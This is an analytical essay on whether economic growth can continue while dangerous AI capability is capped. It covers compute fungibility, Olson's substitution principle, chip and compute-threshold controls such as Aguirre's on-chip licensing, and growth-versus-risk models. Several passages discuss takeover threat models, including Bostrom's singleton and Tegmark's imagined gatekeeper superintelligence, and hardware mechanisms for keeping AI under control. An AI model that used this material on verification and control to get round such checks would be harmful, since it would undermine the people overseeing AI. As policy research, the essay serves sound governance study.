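# Whether wealth can grow while dangerous AI capability is held down

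## What it means for wealth to convert into capability

Wealth converts into capability when an economy or a firm uses general assets, such as money, electricity and computer chips, to gain the power to do something specific, such as win a war or build a stronger artificial intelligence (AI). This matters to anyone who wants to limit what AI systems can do without making people poorer. A data centre that serves customers can also train a stronger model, so a rule that allows it to serve customers leaves the means of training in place. The question is whether a limit on dangerous AI can hold while the economy keeps growing, or whether it requires limiting growth too.

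The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used its machines in this way. According to its overview of its service, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, every machine answers users at the daytime peak, and at night, when demand falls, DeepSeek moves some of them to research and training. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, did both jobs on the same chips at the same time. They replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight Nvidia processors, which used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average because operators buy enough chips for the busiest seconds. Their system uses the spare capacity for the slowest part of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), in which the model attempts tasks, and gives customers' requests priority when they surge. Training throughput rose to between 1.3 and 3.3 times that of a fixed set of chips, and the service still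 met its response-time targets. However, a chip that changes jobs outright needs tens of seconds to load another model, and copying an updated model between data centres can take up to 145 seconds with existing tools. The tests also used small models and at most 64 serving chips.

At the largest sites, companies switch compute between uses through contracts. A SpaceX stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes compute that SpaceX can use for its own model, Grok 5, or rent to others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent some of it for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated less than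 a third on serving customers.

### Terms

Wealth means the output and productive assets of an economy or a firm that are not yet committed to one use. Capability means the power to do a specified thing. Strategic capability is power over rivals, and AI capability is what AI systems can do. Fungibility is how easily a holder can switch a resource from one purpose to another, and it varies considerably between the stages of turning money into an AI model. An owner can switch a finished data centre to a different task in seconds, or in months if a tenant is using it. Turning money into a data centre takes longer. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the building time of a gigawatt-scale site at about two years.

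Compute means both the computing work that chips do and the stock of chips that can do it. Training uses compute to create or improve a model, while inference uses it to run a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own research. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's mathematical model of an economy undergoing automation, treats inference as a cost that recurs with every use and training as a fixed cost, since a developer can copy a finished model at will.

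A model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer, so extra inference can partly substitute for training. *GATE* represents this by multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is the factor by which inference grows and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training. The substitution works only for a few factors of ten. Within that range, chips that are never used for training still add to capability, so capability could grow even under a rule that forbids training but allows inference.

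In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

A singleton might want to cap capability because it keeps its position only while nobody catches up in the technologies its security depends on. A government, or several governments under a treaty, might want a cap because they have concluded that stronger AI threatens national security or human survival. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers this second case.

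People can want to cap AI capability without wanting less wealth. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the scenario, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and AI capability pauses in the mid-2030s at a level above the best human experts. Kokotajlo also favours a nearer-term rule under which companies would devote 80% of their compute to customers and 20% to research and development, roughly the reverse of Anthropic's present split.

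### The argument for capping wealth

A short argument stands against the hope of growth under a cap.

1. Wealth converts readily into dangerous capability.
2. Nobody can hold the capability down by capping some narrower input instead.
3. The cap on capability must hold.

Therefore whoever keeps the cap must also cap wealth.

The conclusion needs premise 2 as much as premise 1. Suppose money could be turned into dangerous AI overnight, but every route required a kind of chip that only a handful of factories make. An authority could then ration the chips and let everything else grow. Barnett describes a regime of this type, in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and let inference on existing models continue. Whether this would work depends on how scarce the chips are and how well an actor without them can substitute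 something else. Suppose instead that no such bottleneck exists, but conversion takes thirty years and wastes most of the money. Growth this decade would then pose little threat to a cap this decade.

"Readily" in premise 1 also needs a standard, and the natural one is how quickly whoever enforces the cap can act. The argument works only if conversion finishes before the enforcer can notice it and step in. Ninety days, though slow to an engineer, is fast for a treaty body.

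The data-centre example is good evidence that compute is fungible, but compute is a small part of wealth, so the example supports premise 1 less than it first appears to. A bakery's equipment can't train a model, for instance. Its owner would have to sell bread and spend the money on chips or rented computing time, and a limit on chips would apply to that purchase without limiting bread production.

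Premise 3 is a goal, and it can be more or less strict. A cap on capability that has to last three years can tolerate leaks that would ruin a permanent one. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 but finds a cap on wealth intolerable can also conclude that the cap on capability must be lifted.

A cap on wealth is necessary if capability cannot stay capped while wealth grows, and sufficient if capability would stay capped once wealth stopped growing. Either can be true without the other. An authority that controlled every advanced chip factory might be able to cap capability without limiting wealth. A country whose economy stopped growing could still put a larger share of its output into AI, or wait for chips to get cheaper. The three premises, even if all true, establish only that a cap on wealth is necessary.

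### How much compute an economy can afford

A simple formula helps with both questions:

**affordable effective compute = efficiency of methods × share of wealth spent × wealth ÷ price of compute**

Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half the arithmetic, each operation counts double. In *GATE*, a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars, where H is the raw compute that a dollar buys and S is the efficiency of methods. The budget is wealth times the share spent, and dividing it by that price gives the formula. *GATE* assumes that a $30,000 Nvidia H100 chip performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. A country with an output of $1 trillion that spent 1% of it on such chips would get roughly 10²⁸ operations a year.

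The terms multiply, so their growth rates are easy to compare. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. An automated economy here is one where AI systems and robots do most of the work people would otherwise do.

| Term | Assumed yearly change | Effect on affordable compute after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, ordinary economy | up 2% | × 1.10 | × 1.22 |
| Wealth, automated economy | up 85% | × 22 | – |
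| Price of compute | down 30% | × 6 | × 35 |
| Efficiency of methods | doubles | × 32 | × 1,024 |

If only wealth and chip prices change, affordable compute in the ordinary economy grows 43-fold in ten years. If a government froze wealth for the whole decade, it would still grow 35-fold, and the country would reach 43-fold about seven months late. In the automated economy, affordable compute grows about 129-fold in five years, but only 6-fold if wealth is frozen. Falling prices would need more than eight further years to make up that difference. Wealth is therefore a minor factor in an ordinary economy but a major one in an automated economy. If methods also double in efficiency every year, the delay from freezing wealth shrinks to about ten weeks in the ordinary economy and three years in the automated one.

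The 85% is the Plan A figure, held constant for five years. The 30% comes from Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, and it fits the measurements fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which amounts to a price fall of about 33% a year. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%, which would give multipliers from 22 to about 160 over ten years. Even the bottom of that range is far larger than a factor of 1.22.

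Efficiency of methods is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold gain per year, and the estimates Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold, so the yearly doubling in the table is cautious. Market prices offer a rough check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold per year. After dividing out Epoch AI's figure of a 49% yearly gain from hardware, the remaining factor of about three to seven reflects better methods and any change in sellers' profit margins.

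Better methods also improve what existing chips can do, whereas better hardware has to be bought. *GATE* puts the yearly loss of computing stock to wear and obsolescence at around 30%. So if an authority stopped all purchases of new chips, effective compute would still grow by about 40% a year, provided that methods kept doubling in efficiency each year.

The share of wealth spent on AI has probably grown more than wealth itself in recent years. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. No economy grows nearly that fast, so almost all of the increase must come from spenders committing a larger share of their wealth. But an actor that spends 1% of its wealth on AI can raise its spending at most a hundredfold without getting richer. At 3.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in under four years, and after that its spending could grow only as fast as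 its wealth.

A freeze on wealth alone therefore looks far from sufficient, because prices keep falling, methods keep improving, and the share can rise for a while. The main reason to doubt this is that the terms are not independent. In *GATE*, hardware and methods improve because someone pays for the research, so progress in both would probably slow if the economy stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence of a different link. It estimates that efficiency in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, has improved about 2.1-fold a year, and attributes 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. At a constant scale, efficiency would improve by only about 9% a year. On that estimate, the country that bought no new chips would lose effective compute every year,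 because its chips would wear out faster than its methods improved. A freeze on wealth alone is much looser than a ban on chips, since the same budget buys more compute each year and training runs can keep growing.

The factor of 22 for the automated economy needs a similar discount. *GATE* makes the cost of adding compute rise more than quadratically with the rate of investment, because chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand at will. An economy that became 22 times richer in five years would get 22 times the compute only if those factories kept pace. Wealth in such an economy also depends on compute, since AI systems running on the chips produce much of the output. Plan A uses that dependence to limit growth. As Rodriguez and Cox describe, countries hold growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the permits. This already caps wealth, though the cap is generous,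 since an economy that doubled every year would be 32 times larger after five years.

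## The case that a cap on capability must become a cap on wealth

People who expect a cap on capability to spread to the whole economy mostly do so because they accept premise 2. They think an actor who loses one input will find another way to do the same job, so an authority has to keep restricting more inputs until its restrictions cover nearly everything. The American economist Mancur Olson developed this idea in the early 1960s to explain why blockades and bombing in the two world wars so often achieved less than their planners had hoped.

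### Olson's principle

Olson held that only the uses of a good can be essential, not the good itself. People in a rich country eat partly to stay alive and partly for pleasure, and when food runs short they can give up the pleasure first. They can also meet the essential need by eating potatoes instead of beef.

The economic historian Mark Harrison describes Olson's evidence in a column for VoxEU. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Allied analysts believed that German arms production depended on these bearings, but the bombing had almost no effect on arms production. Manufacturers used plain bearings in the many machines that did not need ball bearings, and Germany moved workers and equipment into new plants in less exposed places. Britain also adapted. Before the war it got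 nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad, and by 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war. The average person still ate about as many calories as before, and the government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war.

Olson blamed the planners' mistake on their models. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, for example, assume that an industry needs a fixed amount of each input per unit of output. If every tank needs a certain number of ball bearings, losing half the bearings means losing half the tanks. Olson pointed out that this result follows entirely from the assumption that substitution is impossible.

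AI companies have inessential uses of compute in Olson's sense. A company that followed Kokotajlo's split, with 80% of compute serving customers and 20% going to research, could multiply its research compute by five without buying more chips if it stopped serving customers. Anthropic, which spends more heavily on research, could increase its research compute by only about 50%. A larger ordinary market for AI therefore leaves more compute for someone to divert, just as a richer diet leaves a besieged country with more food it can give up.

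The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War shows how a narrow limit can widen. Harrison (2023) recounts in *Economic Warfare* that the Allies at first stopped only a short list of "war goods". Germany kept importing the much wider range of goods that its war effort used indirectly, so in March 1915 the Allies extended the blockade to everything bound for German ports. German trade then moved through the Netherlands and Sweden, and the Allies pressed neutral countries to import no more than their own people needed. The blockade became comprehensive only when the United States, the largest neutral trader, entered the war in April 1917. By then a limit on arms had become a limit on the German economy, and hunger was killing civilians. Someone who holds this position would expect a cap on AI chips to widen in the same way, and look for the same pattern in the Cold War embargo and the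 Allied limits on post-war German industry.

Wartime aid is further evidence. Under its Lend-Lease programme, the United States sent Britain and the Soviet Union $50 billion of supplies, whose only declared purpose was to promote American defence. The supplies replaced some of what the Soviet economy would otherwise have had to make, so Soviet planners could move their own resources to consumption and investment. In the reverse case, a country that buys robots for its factories can move its own engineers and electricity into AI training. Inspecting how the robots are used would not catch this, because the robots themselves need never do anything the cap forbids.

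### How easy substitution has to be

Whether narrow denial fails depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how well one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in Leontief's tables. Higher values mean easier replacement. A standard production function makes the difference concrete:

**capability = (½ × compute^r + ½ × other inputs^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

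Suppose an authority holds compute at 1 while all other inputs grow from 1 to 100. If σ = 0.5, then r = −1, and capability rises to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ = 2, then r = ½, and capability rises to (5 + 0.5)², or about 30. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Elasticity | Capability when other inputs reach 100 | When they reach 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
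| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, capability has a ceiling however much other wealth grows. At 0.5 the ceiling is so low that an authority could let the rest of the economy grow without limit. At 0.8 it is already 16, which might be far too high for safety, and at 0.9 it would be 512. From 1 upwards there is no ceiling, and a permanent cap on capability would need a cap on wealth, so the position holds only where substitution is easy.

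The Schweinfurt raids may have failed because they destroyed too small a share of the bearing supply, not because substitution was easy. Suppose, in the same formula, that bearings make up 1% of the cost of weapons and that σ is only 0.5. Losing half the bearings then lowers output by 1%, which nobody would notice in wartime. Losing 99% of them halves output, and losing 99.9% cuts it by about nine-tenths. Olson himself thought denial fails mainly when the economy is rich and the interruption only partial. His counterexample was German oil. Germany had no natural reserves and made fuel from coal, and it lost access to Romania's oilfields in August 1944. By December, its army's plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel. The British and American surveys of the bombing later disagreed about whether attacks on fuel plants or on railways had done more to cause the collapse.

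The finding that AI methods improve by only about 9% a year when training runs stay the same size suggests that research is a poor substitute for compute, which favours a narrow cap. But substitution usually gets easier when people have more time to adapt. Germany built its synthetic fuel industry before the war because it feared a blockade. An elasticity measured over a year or two may be a poor guide to a cap that has to last for decades, because a rich and determined country could use the time to build its own chip factories, and compute would then no longer stay at 1.

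### Whether growth favours unsafe AI

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival, gave a different reason to worry about growth. He pictured a race in which some researchers try to build an AI whose goals remain safe as it improves itself, while others build powerful AI without solving that problem. He expected the safe version to require a long series of mathematical insights, each building on the last. He thought many people could cobble together parts of the unsafe version at the same time, and that it would benefit more from computing power.

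A richer world can hire more researchers and buy more computers, but it can't easily speed up a chain of thought in which each step has to wait for the last. Growth would therefore speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035. He didn't propose slowing the economy deliberately, because he expected such efforts to have little effect and many to be risky. He asked instead whether a conscientious person should avoid opportunities to speed up growth.

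Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument works only if every claim in a long list is true. He thought nobody could defend giving any of them more than even odds. He put the chance that all of them were true below 1%, and even then he expected the harm from growth to be small. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event can look improbable if someone splits one route to it into enough steps and leaves out the other routes.

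Katja Grace, who also studies the future of AI, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions and drew the opposite conclusion. If the population stays the same size, economic growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores can finish work that would otherwise have passed between several people, each of whom had to learn the subject first. On this view, growth makes research less parallel, which helps the safe project.

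Grace's reply addresses researchers' time but not computing power. At ordinary growth rates, though, falling chip prices make the point about computing power weak. Yudkowsky asked readers to compare worlds growing at 1% and 4% a year. If chip prices fall by 30% a year in both, then after twenty years the slower world is only about 20 months behind in the compute it can afford, unless slow growth also slows research on chips and methods. One commenter doubted that it would, because the semiconductor industry already had as much research money as it could use. Yudkowsky's concern would be much stronger in an automated economy.

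### The gatekeeper

An enforcer could also stall technology without intending to. The physicist Max Tegmark describes such a scenario, called "gatekeeper", in his book *Life 3.0*. In Conn's summary (*AI Aftermath Scenarios*, 2017), people create a superintelligent AI whose goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans become common, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress stops for good.

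The gatekeeper is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but its aims are limited and do not concern who gets rich. It stalls technology presumably because, once a civilisation has advanced far enough, better chips, better software and studies of the brain could all lead to a rival, and blocking every route would mean blocking much of science.

This outcome is imagined, so it shows only what people might lose under a cap. It also falls short of a cap on wealth, because a world full of near-human robots could become extremely rich by building more robots, mines and power stations with the technology it already had. Growth would slow only as resources became scarce. In Tegmark's separate "reversion" scenario, people prevent superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. In his "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. Only "reversion"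 requires people to give up the wealth they have.

### Stopping AI and stopping growth

Technology and growth are harder to separate if AI becomes the main source of both. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case against people who call themselves pro-growth but want an exception for AI. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI would then produce nearly all further progress in technology and living standards, so stopping AI would stop nearly all of that progress. The essay compares a pause today with a pause in 1880 on electricity, a single technology that most later ones depended on.

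This argument reverses Olson's, in which growing wealth gives an economy ways around the cap. Here the cap itself cuts off growth, so an authority would hold wealth down even if it never passed a law about wealth. On either argument, capability can't stay capped while wealth grows quickly.

Readers argued below the essay about how much growth a pause would prevent. One commenter predicted that if AI stayed at its 2027 level of intelligence, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as companies adapted existing models to robotics and other work. The commenter thought the remaining problems were ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making chips use less energy. Even with a pause by 2027, the commenter expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030.

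The reply rejected the 10% figure whether or not there is a pause. It added that many proposed pauses would limit the supply of AI chips, which robots also need. A shortage of training data slows robotics more than a shortage of compute does, but companies often produce that data in simulations, which use a lot of compute. Limiting chips would therefore slow robotics, though less directly and less severely than it would slow language models.

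Both sides relied mostly on intuition for their numbers, but their disagreement is useful because it depends on how the cap is designed. A rule against training more intelligent general models could leave most of the robot industry alone, but a limit on all advanced chips could not. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% annual growth, and in about 13 months at Plan A's 85%. A pause that left growth at 5% would give up an enormous amount compared with full automation, yet most people alive today would experience it as a boom. The electricity comparison is ambiguous in the same way, since a pause in 1880 would have prevented a great deal of later growth but let people keep the railways they already had.

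Opponents of caps use this argument most. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster AI development because he expects it to bring better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to billions of people alive now. An opponent of caps and an advocate of capping wealth can agree that capability and wealth rise together, but they disagree about which matters more.

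Yudkowsky now belongs to a third group, which wants to stop the most dangerous AI and keep much of the rest. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, supports exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". How much other AI work could continue would depend on whether governments could verify that nobody was using permitted chips to develop more capable AI. A government that insisted on safety but could not reliably tell dangerous work from the rest would have to forbid both. Better ways of checking would therefore lower the economic cost of a halt.

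### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Wealth might also make a society more willing to protect itself. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, but the rich person has at least as much to lose by dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report, explains that under standard economic assumptions a society that gets richer will eventually "pivot to safety" and accept slower growth in return for better odds of survival.

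Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a model of this. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner decides what fraction of it, x, they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, per year, is:

**risk = constant × A^α × x^β**

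Here α measures how quickly danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. In a poor society the planner sets x at 1, because people need every bit of consumption and the future they might lose is worth less. Risk rises as technology improves. Once people are rich enough, the planner begins to lower x, and eventually risk falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve.

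Civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if risk falls fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. In the model, this happens when γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the literature. In their illustration, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. Their formulas then imply that in the long run consumption grows by 0.8% a year while risk falls by 0.4% a year. People still get richer, but they give up three-fifths of their potential growth for safety.

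Part of the case for capping wealth therefore stands even if this reply is right. In this model, technology always makes the world more dangerous unless someone restrains its use, and the restraint has to tighten as the economy grows. Growth can be safe only because β is assumed to be greater than α. Under that assumption, a society can hold its consumption steady, devote all its new productive capacity to safety and end up safer than before. If β were no greater than α, this would not work, and catastrophe would be inevitable unless consumption fell to zero. Freezing technology wouldn't keep a society safe for ever either, because existing technology would remain dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at about 0.1% a year. At that constant rate, civilisation would have a 97% chance of surviving thirty years but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. Their result is thus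 a much stronger argument against a permanent freeze on growth than against a temporary one.

Faster growth also has only a modest benefit in their illustration. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. The result changes if danger comes from developing new technologies instead of from having them. In that case complete stagnation is safest, and faster growth may raise or lower total risk, depending on how the risks of simultaneous experiments combine. In the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk, which takes this approach, the speed of development makes no difference to the total. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) answer that stagnation isn't perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically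 positive and may well be high.

Critics' most basic objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier solo draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* was that a single equation can't capture the order in which technologies arrive, how dangerous each turns out to be or how well institutions hold up. In a forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why faster growth shortened the period of danger in the draft's graphs without raising its peak. The same reader noted that the graphs covered hundreds of years, and that faster growth appeared to increase the risk over the next hundred, when many people expect advanced AI. The 2024 version has a similar timing problem. In its illustration, risk keeps rising for about another 25 years, so a danger that became acute in the 2030s would arrive before the society was rich enough to respond.

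Safety also has to keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of the economy. In that example, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of lasting survival from a positive number to zero. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument describes almost exactly this situation, since he thought money could do little to hurry safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a more hopeful result because its planner responds to growth by spending more on safety.

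Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to the draft's assumption that society chooses its level of risk as if it were one person weighing consumption against danger. Real governments compete, and fear of falling behind can lead them to invest in dangerous technology however rich their citizens are. A defender of the model replied that he worried more about carelessness for the sake of profit and neglect of future generations than about arms races. Shulman thought rivalry was the larger part of the problem, and pointed out that a world that made decisions as the model assumes would have no nuclear arsenals.

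## The case for capping a few scarce inputs and letting wealth grow

Most rich countries have no nuclear weapons, although Japan and Germany could easily afford them. Treaties, alliances and national choices explain much of this, but controls on enriched uranium and plutonium help too, because no amount of money or conventional explosive can replace these materials in a bomb. These controls didn't require limiting Japan's or Germany's wealth. People who want to cap AI in a similar way reject premise 2 of the argument for capping wealth. They think dangerous AI also depends on an input that money can't replace, and that governments could cap this input while everything else grew. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one such proposal. Like the regime in *The Closing Window*, it would limit the size of training runs and leave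 people the AI they already use. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban dangerous research.

### When one input is enough

Olson's examples suggest that planners often overestimate the damage from losing one good, so a proposal for a narrow cap needs to show that builders of stronger AI cannot easily replace the capped input and that ordinary production needs little of it.

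The production function from the last section can represent both AI capability and ordinary output. Suppose compute stays at 1, all other inputs grow tenfold and σ is 0.5. If compute makes up half the inputs to AI research, capability rises to only 1.8. Companies are spending close to 1% of world output on AI chips and data centres in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If compute makes up a similar share, 1%, of the inputs to ordinary production, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.99/10 + 0.01), or 9.2, compared with 10 if compute had grown as well. The cap lowers output by 8%, but output still grows 9.2-fold, which would take more than a century at 2% a year.

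The result depends heavily on compute making up only 1% of the inputs to ordinary production. If AI systems did half the work in the economy, that share might rise to half, and output would stall at the same point as capability. Capping compute therefore sacrifices much less output than capping wealth only while most production needs little compute, or if an authority can limit some uses of compute and leave the others alone.

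### Why chips are the usual candidate

AI models are easy to copy and send across borders, but a chip can be in only one place, and making another takes a very advanced factory. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses this difference as the basis for a proposal to limit AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them.

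Chips are also easy to detect in large numbers, because a site with enough of them to train a leading model needs a huge building and power supply. An authority can exclude a particular user by stopping sales or switching chips off. It can also measure the work chips do by counting arithmetic operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, adds that developers can estimate a model's training compute before they begin and that outsiders can verify it afterwards. Since frontier training costs many millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers.

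Counting compute requires an agreed standard. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute developers use to generate training data. More fundamentally, compute is only a rough measure of danger. The article recommends using a threshold to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself.

### Aguirre's limits

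Aguirre wants hard limits because rival states could verify a number more easily than a judgment about risk. His chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes an initial cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation that goes into any model's output. No AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, and at that speed it would take about four months to reach the cap. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations a second. In early 2025, about 1,000 H100 chips could run at 10¹⁸ operations a second, as could about $5 million worth of Nvidia's newest processors.

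The total limit of 10²⁷ operations was higher than the compute used in any training run at the time, but the chips that now exist could reach it quickly. *GATE* estimates that an H100 can perform 3 × 10²² operations a year. At that rate, about 33,000 H100s, costing about $1 billion, could reach the limit in a year. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Together, those chips could reach the limit in about 15 hours. OpenAI, with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, could reach it in about a week.

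Several companies already own or rent more than enough chips to break the limit, so an authority would have to enforce it by controlling how companies use their chips, not by keeping chips scarce. This could leave a lot of room for wealth to grow, because the limit applies to each model. A company could run a million chips for its customers provided that no single model exceeded the limit. Over the life of a popular model, inference can use far more compute than training did.

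Aguirre would build much of the control into the chips themselves. Modern phones contain a cryptographic key that helps them block unapproved software and lets the owner lock a stolen phone remotely. An AI chip with a similar key could stop working after a set number of operations unless a regulator renewed its licence. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Training a large model requires very fast connections between many chips, so this would also limit the size of a training run. A regulator could check where a chip was by sending it a signal and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A licence could require signatures from several governments so that no single one controlled it.

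He concedes that within a country this would look a lot like nationalising computation. As chips improve, the limits would also cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single processors. Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so he would also hold developers strictly liable for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, and apply lighter rules to narrower tools.

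### Other inputs an authority could cap

Ownership of compute is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share at about 75%. Rodriguez and Cox report that large data centres, which governments could declare to one another, hold about 99% of the compute relevant to AI. The table compares chips and data centres with the other main inputs, ordered roughly by how easily each can be separated from the ordinary economy, with the easiest first.

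| Input | Current suppliers | AI's share of use | Substitutes | What a cap would cost everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML alone for the machines that etch advanced chips | Shared with phone and computer chips | None yet, though other firms have tried | Fewer and dearer phones and computers |
| AI chips | TSMC makes most; Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them | Nearly all, but the five best-equipped AI developers probably use under half | Consumer chips, very inefficiently | A few per cent on prices for registration and inspection; much more for rationing |
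| Large data centres | A few technology and cloud companies | Most of the newest and largest sites | Smaller sites, less efficiently | Small for inspections; lost cloud and AI services under a ban |
| Electricity | Thousands of power companies using many fuels | About 0.5% of world supply at the end of 2025, perhaps 1% by the end of 2026 | New power stations of almost any kind | Higher bills and shortages for every household and industry |
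| Skilled labour | Universities and employers everywhere | A small share of engineers and scientists | AI models, increasingly | Less research in other fields, and limits on where people may work |
| Money | Every saver, company and government | Nearly 1% of world output in 2026 | Any asset that someone can sell | A cap on wealth itself |

AI chips are a better place for a cap than chip-making equipment, even though the equipment has the fewest suppliers. The same machines make chips for other industries, and those already in factories would keep running after a ban on new ones. AI chips have a few more suppliers, but they have many fewer unrelated uses and poor substitutes. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes that hundreds of ordinary chips can't do the job of one H100 well because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. Even with AI chips, the largest training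 run spread across many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

The electricity figures are rough. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then running worldwide each needed as much power as OpenAI's, they used about 18 gigawatts of the 3,500 or so that the world generates on average. Demand is rising quickly. Anthropic said in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and that training a single frontier model would by then take a 5-gigawatt data centre. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that AI data centres worldwide could need over 130 gigawatts more by 2030, while forecasters expect American generation to grow by only 30 gigawatts by then.

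Electricity would be a bad input to cap, even though power shortages already slow the building of data centres in the United States. AI companies spend far more on hardware than on power, as the Institute for Progress points out, so they can outbid almost anyone in a general shortage. Factories and households would cut back first. A government could instead refuse grid connections to data centres, but that would be a cap on data centres rather than on electricity.

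Skilled labour is scarce now, but may not be for long. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than give it up. The team's median forecasts for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. After that, a limit on the number of human researchers would do less and less to slow AI development.

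### Whether chips are like uranium

Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Critics think the comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that uranium has far fewer uses than chips. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it from the enrichment plant to the reactor without having to track the countless uses of the electricity it generates.

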